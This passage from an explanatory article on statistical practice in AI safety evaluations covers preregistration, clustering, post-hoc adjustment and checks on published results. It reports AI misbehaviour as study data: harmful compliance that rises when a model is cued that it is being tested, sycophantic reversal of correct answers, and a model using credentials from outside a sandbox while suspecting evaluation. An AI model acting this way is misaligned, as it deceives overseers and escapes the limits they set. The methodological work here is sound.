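Writing this down would have shown immediately that the study was too small. With 24 queries, the minimum detectable effect is 12 points, but the smallest effect that matters under the plan is 5 points. She could then have enlarged the study or called it a pilot.

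Including the fallback line in the plan would have prevented most of the later problems. The fixed-query test would then have been a registered analysis of a narrower claim, and readers would know she hadn't chosen it after seeing the results. It would also need no correction for multiple tests, provided she kept the two claims separate. Whenever the per-query test is significant here, the fixed-query test is too, so running both produces no more false claims about the 24 queries than running the fixed-query test alone.

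Vaccaro wrote a template for such plans and a list of 31 choices that researchers can adjust after seeing results, from the model version to the rules for retrying failed answers. Three bear directly on the unit of analysis: how to aggregate over runs or items, which statistical test to use, and how many answers to collect per condition. Researchers filling in the template give the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the grading model and its prompt, and how they treat refusals. They also report how many prompts and models they tried during development. A researcher who tried fifteen prompts may have kept the one that happened to give the expected result.

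A plan can include conditional rules. In one of Vaccaro's examples, the researcher switches to harder items if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. An evaluator could write a similar rule for queries that almost never draw a harmful answer, as long as she does so before seeing the pilot results.

The evidence that registration helps comes mostly from psychology, where preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies, according to research that Vaccaro cites. Less selective reporting would produce this pattern, but so would a tendency to register riskier hypotheses, which makes the comparison inconclusive.

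### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

An evaluator could run the study first and then register the analysis that worked. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to confirm that they have not started collecting data, but readers can't check this. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a plan that is harder to cheat. The researcher uses current models to settle the prompts and the analysis, registers both along with a list of eligible future models, and runs the confirmatory test on the first eligible model released afterwards.

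They tried this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, a model judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, were AI-generated. In the other, it judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, which should be the later day half the time. They ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a false finding if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or chose the later day at least 53% of the time.

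In the review task, 17 of 23 false findings (73.9%) disappeared on the next model, as did 32 of 44 (72.7%) in the diary task. Thomas and colleagues also registered their own experiment, and 6 of the 7 false findings on the last model before registration disappeared on the first model after it.

The diary result is less impressive than it looks. With 100 items, the standard error is about 5 points, so chance alone will often push a model past 53%. In the published results, 44 of 184 usable combinations (24%) gave false findings. A combination picked at random would therefore have given no false finding about 76% of the time, close to the 72.7% observed after a false finding. The false findings in this task were probably mostly luck, which any fresh test would have exposed. In the review task, only 12% of combinations gave false findings, but these carried over to the next model 26% of the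 time, so some prompts probably had a lasting bias.

Between August 2025 and May 2026, a researcher who registered on a random day would have waited a median of only 10.3 days for the next eligible model. But testing a new model protects only against tuning the study to an old one. If the cue works unusually well on these 24 queries, it may do so on the next model too. The result would also apply to the next model, so it would not help an evaluator who has to decide about the current one.

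The idea transfers well to queries, though. If the specialists write the confirmatory queries after the evaluator registers her analysis, she can't have tuned the analysis to them.

### Reporting the null result and the new analysis

Suppose the evaluator registered the per-query test but no fallback, got p = 0.08, and only then thought of comparing answers within queries. She can still report both results fairly if she follows these steps:

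1. Report the registered result first, with its interval.
2. State when she chose the new unit and why.
3. Show the two results side by side, and mention any other analyses she tried.
4. Label the new analysis exploratory.
5. Narrow the claim to what the new unit supports.
6. Test the wider claim on fresh queries.

The results paragraph could read:

> We registered a per-query comparison of 24 harmful requests with and without a cue that the conversation was a test. The cue raised the share of harmful answers by an estimated 7.5 percentage points (95% interval −0.9 to 15.9, paired t-test, p = 0.08). This null result does not rule out a rise of 5 points, the smallest effect we consider important. After seeing it, we ran an exploratory test that compares single answers within each request, to see whether the cue had changed the model's behaviour on these requests. It gave the same estimate,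 with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 13.2 (p = 0.009), which suggests that the cue raised harmful compliance on the 24 requests we used. The second test does not account for how much the cue's effect varies between requests, so it does not support a claim about other requests. We ran no other tests of this difference. We have registered a follow-up with 126 new requests and will analyse those separately.

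The reason she gives for the new test must be true. If she ran it because she was disappointed with p = 0.08, she should write "because the registered result was null". The sentence about other tests must also be true, so if she tried four analyses, she should list all four.

The abstract should follow the same order, because many readers will read only that. "A test cue may raise harmful compliance, but a study of 24 requests was inconclusive" is accurate. "Models comply more with harmful requests when they recognise a test (p = 0.009)" presents the exploratory result as a population claim, which the registered test did not support.

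Lin's checklist also includes the number of clusters and the intra-cluster correlation. When comparing conditions, the evaluator should publish the 24 per-query differences too, which take up a few lines and let anyone repeat the registered test.

### Adjusting for a choice made after seeing the data

Labelling an analysis "exploratory" warns readers to be careful without specifying how careful they should be. Sarfati and Vilfort (2025), in *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans*, offer a way to calculate an adjustment. The researcher first states the rule that led her to report an unplanned analysis. This rule defines a deviation set, which contains all the results that would have made her report it. If she reanalysed the data because the registered test was null, her rule is to report the new analysis whenever that test is null.

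Readers therefore see the new estimate only when it comes with a null result. If estimates normally follow a bell curve, the reported ones follow that curve with part of it cut off. The adjusted interval is based on this truncated curve.

In the running example, the per-query test is null when the estimate lies between −8.4 and 8.4 points. For the fixed-set claim, the standard error is 2.9. If the true effect is μ, the probability that a reported estimate falls below the observed 7.5 is

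F(μ) = [Φ((7.5 − μ)/2.9) − Φ((−8.4 − μ)/2.9)] / [Φ((8.4 − μ)/2.9) − Φ((−8.4 − μ)/2.9)]

The adjusted 95% interval runs from the μ at which F is 0.975 to the μ at which it is 0.025, which gives 2.7 to about 40 points. Without the adjustment, the interval is 1.8 to 13.2. The adjusted upper limit is so high because even a very large effect would produce an estimate just under 8.4 whenever the registered test came out null, so an estimate of 7.5 doesn't rule one out.

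The adjustment is greatest near the cutoff. If the observed difference had been 4 points, the lower limit would have stayed at −1.7 and the upper limit would have risen only from 9.7 to about 12. Sarfati and Vilfort reanalysed a sleep experiment whose researchers had pooled two treatments after neither had a significant effect on its own. The effect of the adjustment also varied there, from none to an economically important one, depending on the exact rule assumed for the decision to pool.

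The method corrects for selective reporting but not for the wrong unit of analysis. It assumes that the standard error suits the claim, so an evaluator who used the standard error of 2.9 points for a population claim would still get a wrong answer after the correction. She also has to state her rule honestly.

Sarfati and Vilfort identify two cases that need no adjustment. In the first, the researcher would have reported the analysis whatever the data showed, for example because her plan contained a mistake. In the second, the new estimate is independent of the results that prompted it, for example because it comes from fresh queries. For a near miss like the running example, fresh queries are much more useful than an interval that reaches 40.

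### Why counting significant analyses misleads

Another response to a disputed result is a multiverse analysis, which runs every reasonable analysis and reports all the results. A specification curve plots these results in order of size and shows the choices behind each one. Both methods are useful when several choices are equally defensible, but one unit of analysis is usually more defensible than the others.

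Earlier sections gave seven analyses of the running example:

| Analysis | p-value | Suits a population claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test on query averages | 0.08 | Yes |
| Sign flips over queries | 0.08 | Yes |
| Cluster-robust standard error, normal distribution | 0.06 | Nearly, but slightly too lenient |
| Unpaired test on query averages | 0.33 | No, too strict |
| Pooled two-proportion test | 0.04 | No |
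| Fixed-query test | 0.009 | No |
| Shuffling answers within queries | 0.01 | No |

Three of the seven analyses are significant, but none of those three suits a population claim, so calling the evidence "moderately robust" would be misleading. An evaluator could also raise the count to four of eight by adding a logistic regression without random slopes, which is nearly the same test as the fixed-query one. A specification curve would be even more misleading. All seven analyses give the same estimate of 7.5 points, so the curve would be flat, and readers might take that for strong agreement.

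Even valid analyses are not independent evidence when they use the same answers. Suppose she uses two graders, two treatments of refusals and three phrasings of the analysis prompt, which gives 12 per-query analyses. If the queries happen to favour the cue, nearly all 12 may be significant, so 11 significant results could be little better evidence than one.

A sound multiverse analysis starts from a fixed claim and excludes analyses that aren't valid tests of it. It then varies only the choices that remain arbitrary and reports the range of estimates. Thomas and colleagues object that researchers can also choose their robustness checks selectively. Vaccaro would address this by registering the whole set in advance, along with a rule for combining the results, such as reporting the worst case. This addresses selective reporting, but the evaluator still has to remove the invalid analyses first.

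### Planning the follow-up

With 10 answers per query in each condition, the earlier sample-size formula gives 126 new queries to detect an effect of 5 points and 56 to detect the 7.5 points she observed. If the true effect is 5 points, a follow-up with 56 queries has only 46% power, though it would save $14,000 at the earlier price of $200 per query.

The larger study is the better choice because it can detect the smallest effect that matters, and it would have about 99% power if the effect is 7.5 points. If she registers a one-sided test for a rise, 99 queries are enough.

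The specialists should write the new queries from the same instructions as the old ones, without knowing which old queries showed the largest effects. If they imitate those queries, the follow-up will sample a different population.

#### Adding queries to the old ones

It would take less work to add 24 queries to the original 24 and repeat the test on all 48. If the cue has no effect, the first test has a 5% chance of a false positive. The second test adds to that chance, but half of its data are the same, so the total is 8.3% rather than the nearly 10% that two independent tests would give. If she keeps adding 24 queries and retesting, the total reaches about 14% by the fifth test.

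A sequential threshold prevents this by making each test stricter. For two equally spaced tests, a threshold of 0.029 at each keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Another common scheme uses about 0.005 for the first test and 0.048 for the second, which suits an evaluator who would stop early only for a very clear result. With this scheme, she could register a study of 126 queries, test the results after 63, and lose almost no power.

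She has to choose the scheme before the first test. In the running example, she has already tested the first 24 queries at 0.05 and would have announced the result if it had been significant. That test used the whole 5% allowed for false positives, so any threshold that lets the combined data reach significance would push the overall false-positive rate above 5%.

She can still test the new queries alone. The first result influenced her decision to run the follow-up, but it can't influence the scores on queries that didn't exist yet, so the new test has a false-positive rate of 5%. She needs to report both studies, because two independent tests at 5% have a 9.75% chance of producing at least one false positive, and readers can allow for this only if they know about both. The combined estimate is also worth reporting as a secondary result.

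### Three published disclosures

#### A coarser unit than registered

Abliteration is the editing of an open model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested whether this changes anything else. Two original models and their edited versions predicted whether 60 Polish shares would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks, with five predictions per share per week. The edited versions predicted a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points in one model family (95% interval 8.5 to 16.0) and 7.4 in the other (5.0 to 9.7).

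The registered plan was to reduce each set of five predictions to a consensus and treat each of the 1,080 combinations of share and week as a unit. Fafuła instead calculated the intervals by resampling whole weeks, of which there were only 18. Fafuła's stated reason is that this allows for any correlation between predictions made in the same week.

This change made the test more demanding, so it didn't turn a null result into a positive one. Resampling only 18 clusters tends to give intervals that are slightly too narrow, but these are far enough from zero that it doesn't matter. The disclosure would be better if it gave the result for the registered unit next to the new one, so readers could see how much the change mattered.

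Fafuła is equally open about less flattering deviations. One registered hypothesis concerned the share of predictions with a confidence of 0.45 or less, but almost no predictions had confidence that low. The paper reports the hypothesis as not confirmed and labels a looser cutoff exploratory, which in one model family gave the opposite of the predicted result. Another hypothesis depended on a list of words expressing doubt. The plan required the list to be fixed before the run, but Fafuła fixed it only afterwards and therefore downgraded that test to exploratory.

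#### Fifty more tasks after a null result

When a coding agent's conversation grows too long, the software shortens it and the agent loses its earlier findings. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Renor (2026) used a small Gemma 4 model to test an automatic reminder of the agent's last finding.

| Tasks | Solved with reminder | Solved without | Difference in points (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
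| First 48 | 29 | 25 | 8.3 (−2.1 to 18.3) | 0.22 |
| 50 new tasks | 18 | 23 | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.7) | 0.125 |
| All 98 | 47 | 48 | −1.0 (−8.3 to 6.3) | 1.0 |

After the null result on the first 48 tasks, Renor registered 50 more, with their own primary test, before running any of them. The analysis combining both sets was secondary. The running example needs the same procedure. Renor also shows why a promising null result needs a follow-up, since the 8.3-point difference on the first 48 tasks could have been reported as a "trend", but it reversed in the follow-up.

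But the follow-up was too small to confirm the first result. Between two runs of the same tasks without the reminder, 9 of the 48 outcomes differed. With that much noise, a study of 50 tasks has only about 27% power to detect a difference of 8.3 points, and reaching 80% power would take more than 200 tasks. Only 105 of the available tasks worked properly, so Renor would have had to find new ones to run such a study.

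The paper also discloses 23 unplanned tests. A few gave p-values below 0.05, but none survived a correction for all 23. Two patterns that Renor noticed on one computing platform did not reappear in a registered test on another. The first study's registration is weaker because Renor finalised the primary analysis only five minutes before saving the first results, according to a timestamped log.

#### A change in what the study measured

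In *Exploratory As-Analyzed No-Detection of Culturally-Marked Predicate-Triggered PII Amplification*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) asked whether a system that answers questions from a set of documents reveals more personal data when a question contains a cultural stereotype. Their registered measure was the leak rate after a safety filter, for requests to summarise a document, but they never ran that analysis. They instead measured leaks before filtering, using direct questions.

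The paper calls this a change of estimand, the quantity a study sets out to estimate, and concludes that it has no confirmatory result. This is stricter than just listing a deviation, and it is correct, because a leak that a filter would catch poses a different risk from one that reaches the user.

Part of the change had a good reason. Summary requests leaked data 96% to 100% of the time, which left almost no room for stereotypes to increase the rate. A staged plan could have included a rule to switch to direct questions if the leak rate in a pilot exceeded 90%. The new measure could then have been confirmatory.

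Li and colleagues also show old and new results side by side. For the Latin American questions, the first analysis found 10 percentage points less leakage with stereotypes (p = 0.006), the opposite of the hypothesis. They traced this to the comparison questions, which had an unusually high leak rate of 80%. With a new set of comparison phrases, the rate fell to 70% and the difference disappeared. Most of the "leaked" names they checked were repetitions of the name in the question. After excluding names, they found no significant difference in any of the four cultures they tested. They describe this as "no detection" because the study could detect only differences of about 13 points or more.

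### Whether registration is too slow for safety work

Registration would be a bad rule for safety work if it required evaluators to wait for 126 new queries before telling anyone about a worrying signal.

This restriction applies only to what the researcher can call confirmed, so she can still send the safety team a message the same day: "The cue may raise harmful compliance by about 7.5 points. The interval runs from −0.9 to 15.9, and we are testing new queries." The team can add a safeguard or hold back an update while the follow-up runs. Under the earlier decision rule, the recommendation was to hold back the update given these same numbers, even though the result was not significant.

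Rigidity is a more serious concern. Sarfati and Vilfort mention an economics experiment with a 159-page plan, whose researchers later registered ten more plans totalling another 368 pages. Vaccaro accepts that a strict plan sometimes forces researchers to report an analysis they now consider inferior. But they can also report the better analysis, and in a survey that Sarfati and Vilfort cite, 83% of experimental economists supported deviations from a plan if researchers disclose them. A test with two conditions and one main outcome also needs far less planning than a large social experiment.

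Much safety work doesn't need registration. A red team looking for new failures, for example, has to decide what to try next based on what it finds. Registration matters when the team then claims how often a failure occurs or what makes it more likely.

Some researchers argue that registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds, since anyone can rerun it. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes selective reporting easier, and that rerunning the published version would only reproduce the selected result. A real replication of a safety evaluation also needs new queries, which are not as cheap to produce as answers.

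Publishing a plan can cause harm if it contains dangerous prompts, and developers might train their models on the test queries. The evaluator can avoid both problems by publishing a hash of the plan instead, which is a short code calculated from the file. If anyone edits the file, its hash changes. Fafuła recorded a hash of the prompt, and Renor used one to freeze the registration. Some registries also let researchers keep a plan private for a limited time.

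She can also register in advance when she will raise an alarm. For example, she might plan to tell the safety team about any rise with a per-query p-value below 0.20, but call an effect confirmed only if the p-value is below 0.05. With 24 queries, the looser threshold would detect a true 5-point rise about 48% of the time instead of 23%, but about one in ten cues with no effect would also trigger an alarm. The p-value of 0.08 in the running example would have met the looser threshold, so she could have alerted the safety team without changing the unit of analysis.

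## Checking a published evaluation

Most people who rely on a safety evaluation see only the report, not the individual answers or the evaluator's notes. They can still check a good deal by counting the units, comparing the test with the claim and doing some arithmetic.

### Counting queries, answers, templates and models

A reader should first find the number of distinct queries, answers per query in each condition, templates behind the queries, and models. Together, these numbers should account for the total number of answers. If they don't, the evaluator may have dropped some runs or collected more answers to some queries than to others.

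*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage that AI agents cause during routine tasks, passes this check. One model attempted 14 tasks eight times each and six tasks 16 times each, which gives the 208 runs listed. The unit of analysis is the "cell", meaning one task on one model, and the paper reports a count and an interval for each cell. This model caused damage in three of its 20 cells. On one task it caused damage in 12 of 16 runs (interval 48% to 93%). For a task with no damage in eight runs, the upper limit on the damage rate is 37%.

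Templates matter most when a program generates the queries. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a method for auditing AI systems with generated conversations, points out that if the program never generates a certain kind of situation, that kind can't affect the result, however many conversations the audit includes.

### Finding the unit behind the error bars

The degrees of freedom often show the unit of analysis. A paired t-test with 23 degrees of freedom used 24 units, so if the study had 24 queries and 480 answers, the evaluator averaged the answers to each query first. An unpaired t-test with 478 degrees of freedom on the same data treated every answer as a separate observation.

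If a report gives only a percentage and a standard error, the reader can work backwards. For a yes-or-no score with share p, the number of independent answers that the standard error implies is

p(1 − p) / SE²

In the running example, the harmful share with the cue is 23.75%. A standard error of 2.75 points would imply 240 independent answers, so the evaluator must have counted every answer separately. A standard error of 5.4 points would imply about 62, which shows that she allowed for clustering. (For a 95% interval, the reader first divides half its width by 1.96.)

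The next step is to compare the test's unit of analysis with the wording of the claim in the abstract, because a test that treats each answer as a separate observation doesn't support a claim about requests in general.

Finally, the reader should look for a dated, registered plan and compare its main outcome, unit of analysis and exclusions with those in the results. Without a plan, it is safest to treat the p-values as exploratory. A unit that changes for a single outcome is a warning sign, especially if the report gives the original unit's result only in a footnote. So is a test that the report describes in its methods section but omits from its results. Deviations are acceptable if the evaluator discloses them as the previous section describes. The registration for *No Task Fails Every Time* labelled one group of models exploratory in advance, and the confirmatory totals exclude that group.

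### How much clustering a result can withstand

Suppose a report compares two conditions with different queries in each, and its test treats every answer as independent. The correct p-value depends on the correlation between answers to the same query. If the report doesn't give that correlation, the reader can still calculate how high it would have to be for the result to lose significance.

Clustering divides the test statistic z by the square root of the design effect. The result therefore stops being significant at the 5% level once the design effect exceeds (z/1.96)². Because the design effect is 1 + (K − 1) times the intra-cluster correlation, the break-even correlation is

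((z/1.96)² − 1) / (K − 1)

For example, imagine a report in which one model gives 60 harmful answers out of 400 and another gives 96 out of 400. Each model answered its own set of 40 prompts ten times. The pooled test gives z = 3.21 and p = 0.001. Since (3.21/1.96)² is 2.69 and 1.69/9 is 0.19, the difference would no longer be significant at the 5% level if the correlation between answers to the same prompt were above 0.19. With the running example's correlation of 0.375, z falls to 1.54 and p rises to 0.12.

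If a report gives only a p-value, the reader can convert it to z. The table shows the break-even correlation for some common cases.

| Reported p-value | z | 5 answers per query | 10 answers | 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.58 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 3.29 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.0001 | 3.89 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

The correlations measured in earlier sections ranged from about 0.3 for the number of ideas in a creative task to 0.95 for code problems, so with ten answers per query, even a result with p = 0.0001 could lose significance after correcting for clustering. The design effect can't exceed K, so with ten answers per query, a z above 6.2 stays significant whatever the correlation within queries. If the queries come from templates, K should be the number of answers per template.

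#### Paired designs

This calculation doesn't work when both conditions use the same queries, because pairing cancels the differences between queries that the correlation measures. A cue that adds exactly 8 points to every query could be easy to detect even with a correlation of 0.9. A paired result can still be unreliable if the effect varies between queries, for instance if the cue adds 40 points on some and subtracts 20 on others.

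The reader should therefore ask how much the per-query differences would have to vary. With n queries and an average difference d, significance disappears when their standard deviation exceeds

d × √n / 1.96

In the running example, the limit is 17.8 points, using 2.07 instead of 1.96 because there are only 24 queries. Random variation in the answers alone would produce a standard deviation of about 14 points. Because variances add, the total would reach the limit if the cue's true effect varied across queries with a standard deviation of only about 11 points. A reader without the data can't know whether it does, but that much variation is plausible when the average effect is 7.5 points. The actual standard deviation of the differences is 20 points, which is above the limit, so the per-query test gave a null result.

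### Six models and 200 hotel reviews

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, tested whether sycophancy increases when a conversation gives the model chances to reconsider, as often happens in AI agents. Six models from three laboratories classified 200 hotel reviews, half genuine and half fabricated, as truthful or deceptive. In the baseline condition, the model answered once. In the main test condition, a simulated user then contradicted the model ("I think you're wrong") and asked it to reconsider. In two other conditions, the model was either asked "Are you sure?" or told to list reasons for and against its answer.

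The main measure is the share of reviews that a model calls truthful. According to the paper, this share rose by 12.8 percentage points on average under contradiction (z = 5.72, p < 0.001). The test compares 1,200 answers in each condition, one from each of six models for each of 200 reviews. The models ran with sampling randomness turned off.

Clustering by review can't explain this result. Each review has six answers per condition, so the design effect is at most 6, and z would still be at least 2.3. The test also doesn't account for both conditions using the same reviews, which probably makes it too strict.

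Clustering by model is a bigger concern, because each model gave 200 answers in each condition. The same six models took part in both conditions, so only variation in the effect across models matters. The share rose by 4 to 15 points, with a standard deviation of 3.9, and the result would stay significant up to a standard deviation of 10.6. If the two conditions had used different models, a correlation of 0.04 between answers from the same model would have been enough to remove the significance. The actual correlation is about 0.17, since the baseline share ranged from 30.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 92.5% for GPT-4.1.

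| Unit | Number of units | Test | p-value | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1,200 per condition | Pooled z-test | below 0.001 | These six models do this on reviews of this kind |
| Model | 6 | Sign test | 0.03 | Models of this kind do this on these reviews |
| Model | 6 | Paired t-test | 0.0009 | Same claim, with an average rise of 7 to 15 points |
| Laboratory | 3 | Paired t-test | 0.03 | Models from other laboratories do this too |
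| Task | 1 | None possible | – | Scaffolding has this effect on other tasks |

All p-values except the first are recalculated from the published shares. The results table shows a rise in all six models, five of them individually significant. An appendix mentions a "consistent directional pattern across 5 of 6 models", and a reader who relied on that phrase would enter five rises instead of six in the sign test and get p = 0.22.

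So the statistical evidence for a rise is good at every level except the task level, because the study used only one task. Jittham acknowledges this limit, and also that the study simulated the scaffolding without giving the models tools or goals.

#### What the measure and the tables add

The rise may not be sycophancy, however, because the study's main measure tracks movement towards "truthful" rather than towards the user. The user always contradicted the model, whichever answer it had given. A model that gave in every time would reverse every verdict, so GPT-4.1's share of "truthful" verdicts would fall from 92.5% to 7.5%. On the study's measure, that would look like a large fall in sycophancy.

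A better measure is how often the models changed their answers. On average, they changed them for 25% of reviews when the user contradicted them and for 8% when the user only asked whether they were sure. The rate was higher under contradiction in all six models, which is fair evidence that disagreement had an effect beyond that of asking them to reconsider.

Readers can also check a headline figure by recalculating it from the report's own tables. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, did this for a study that claimed a 115% improvement from adding emotional phrases to prompts. That figure was for the best-performing phrase. In the study's own results, the average improvement across all the phrases was 4.42% on the same group of tasks.

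The same kind of check turns up several problems in the sycophancy study:

- The six rises average 11.2 points, not 12.8. The published z of 5.72 fits the lower figure.
- The models changed a right answer to a wrong one in 19.4% of cases and a wrong answer to a right one in about 6%. Accuracy should therefore have fallen by about 13 points, but the reported fall is 6.3.
- GPT-4.1 supposedly abandoned a right answer on 26 reviews. Its accuracy before and after the contradiction leaves room for at most 15.
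- The abstract claims larger effects in more capable models. Models trained to reason before answering showed a rise of 11.3 points and the others 11.0, and the reasoning model had the larger rise in only one of the three pairs.

Differences in the models' first answers between the two conditions could explain the second and third problems without any error, but probably not gaps this large, because the first prompt was identical and the randomness was turned off. The rise in "truthful" verdicts remains despite these errors, but the accuracy figures need to be checked against the raw answers before a reader can rely on them.

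### How repeated runs were merged

Evaluators often rerun part of a study because a model timed out or they found money for more samples. They then have to decide which runs to use, and readers rarely learn how they chose. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) tested how much this decision affected a ranking in his own study.

The study measured how well repeated runs agreed when eight models extracted the structure of a prompt, such as its rules and conditions. The score for two runs is the number of items found in both divided by the number found in either, so 1 means perfect agreement. Sarkar collected the data in several rounds with different time budgets, and some combinations of prompt and model appeared in more than one round. It is reasonable either to use the round with the larger budget or to use the earliest round and take later ones only for prompts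 it didn't cover.

| Model | Larger budget first | Earliest first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.94 (2nd) | 0.93 (2nd) |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.77 (4th) | 0.69 (5th) |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.76 (5th) | 0.68 (6th) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.70 (6th) | 0.70 (4th) |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 0.58 (7th) | 0.65 (7th) |

The choice changed the results of four of the eight models. MiniMax M2.7 rose two places although its score stayed the same. The study's headline figure, the share of combinations in which every run agreed, fell from 27.6% to 20.5%. Sarkar first estimated a change of only four points because he had replaced one model's results instead of applying the second rule to all the models.

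Even under one rule, the top of the ranking was uncertain. When Sarkar resampled the prompts, the last-placed model stayed last 99% of the time, but each of the top two kept its place only 68% of the time. The leader, MiniMax M2.1, had usable results for only three prompts, compared with 22 for the runner-up. It also appeared far more consistent than its successor, M2.7 (0.96 against 0.70), but the models shared only two prompts and both scored a perfect 1 on those, so the gap came from the prompts they didn't share. A reader should therefore check that two models answered the same queries before comparing their averages.

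The same choice arises whenever an evaluator combines old and new runs, although this study tested extracting structure from prompts rather than safety, and one self-audit can't show how common such problems are. A careful report states the rule it used and gives the result under at least one alternative. Readers may not be able to check the result by rerunning the study, because the provider withdrew four of the eight models within ten weeks of the measurements.

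### What developers disclose

These checks need numbers that developers often leave out. In July 2026, Kaur reported a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Only one result included both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate, and none of the documents included the information about clustering needed to interpret such a rate. The documents date from 2023 to May 2025, so the review describes past practice.

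Kaur also proposes a template with 22 fields, to fill in for each category of harm whenever a test finds nothing. These are the most useful fields for the checks above:

| Field | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Trial unit | Whether one trial is a prompt, a whole campaign or a rerun |
| Counts | Exact number of trials and of harmful results, in the same unit |
| Answers per prompt | Exact number |
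| Intra-cluster correlation | An estimate from the run, or an upper limit |
| Upper limit on the harm rate | One from the raw counts and one that allows for clustering |
| Minimum detectable effect | Fixed before the test |
| Success rate of the procedure | Measured on a model known to be unsafe, and measured or bounded for an acceptable one |
| Claim | The strongest claim that the design supports |

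The last field would change the wording of many reports. Suppose a developer finds no harmful answers on 520 prompts in a category where the true rate may be around 1 in 10,000. Kaur says the developer should claim only that the rate is below about 1 in 174, and not just state that no harmful outputs occurred.

Kaur says that laboratories already hold all the data the template requires. That is true of the counts, but some other fields, such as the success rate on an unsafe reference model or on new kinds of attack, may need extra experiments. The template also covers only one model at a time, so comparing models requires the per-query differences too.

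#### More recent disclosures

In the executive summary of its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026), Anthropic describes the model's election-integrity results as slightly lower than its predecessor's "but within the margin of error". The summary doesn't include the margin or the unit of analysis used to calculate it, so readers need the detailed results to apply the checks in this section.

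Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Its system card includes some exact counts. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes one from a biology exercise, in which 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without the model. The exact 95% interval for that share is 54% to 96%, assuming the participants were independent. But the card also refers to teams, whose members may have influenced each other. The count records what participants believed, so it is not a harm rate.

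One headline safety result reached the press as percentages. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep the model away from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The rates for earlier models allow a rough check, treating the comparison as unpaired and taking 1,800 as the number of scenarios:

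| Earlier model | Its rate | z for the difference from Mythos 5.2 | Design effect that would remove significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.3 | Not significant to begin with |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 16.5 | 71 |

The lead over Opus 5.5 amounts to about four scenarios and could easily be chance. Whether the lead over Sonnet 5.5 is significant depends on how the scenarios were made. If they came in groups of ten variants, a correlation of about 0.15 within groups would make the lead non-significant. The improvement on Mythos 5.1 is secure, because it would lose significance only if the 1,800 scenarios carried no more information than about 25 independent ones.

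These calculations don't show how the model behaves outside a test. Help Net Security also reports that Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being evaluated than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic therefore considers its behaviour in real use harder to predict.
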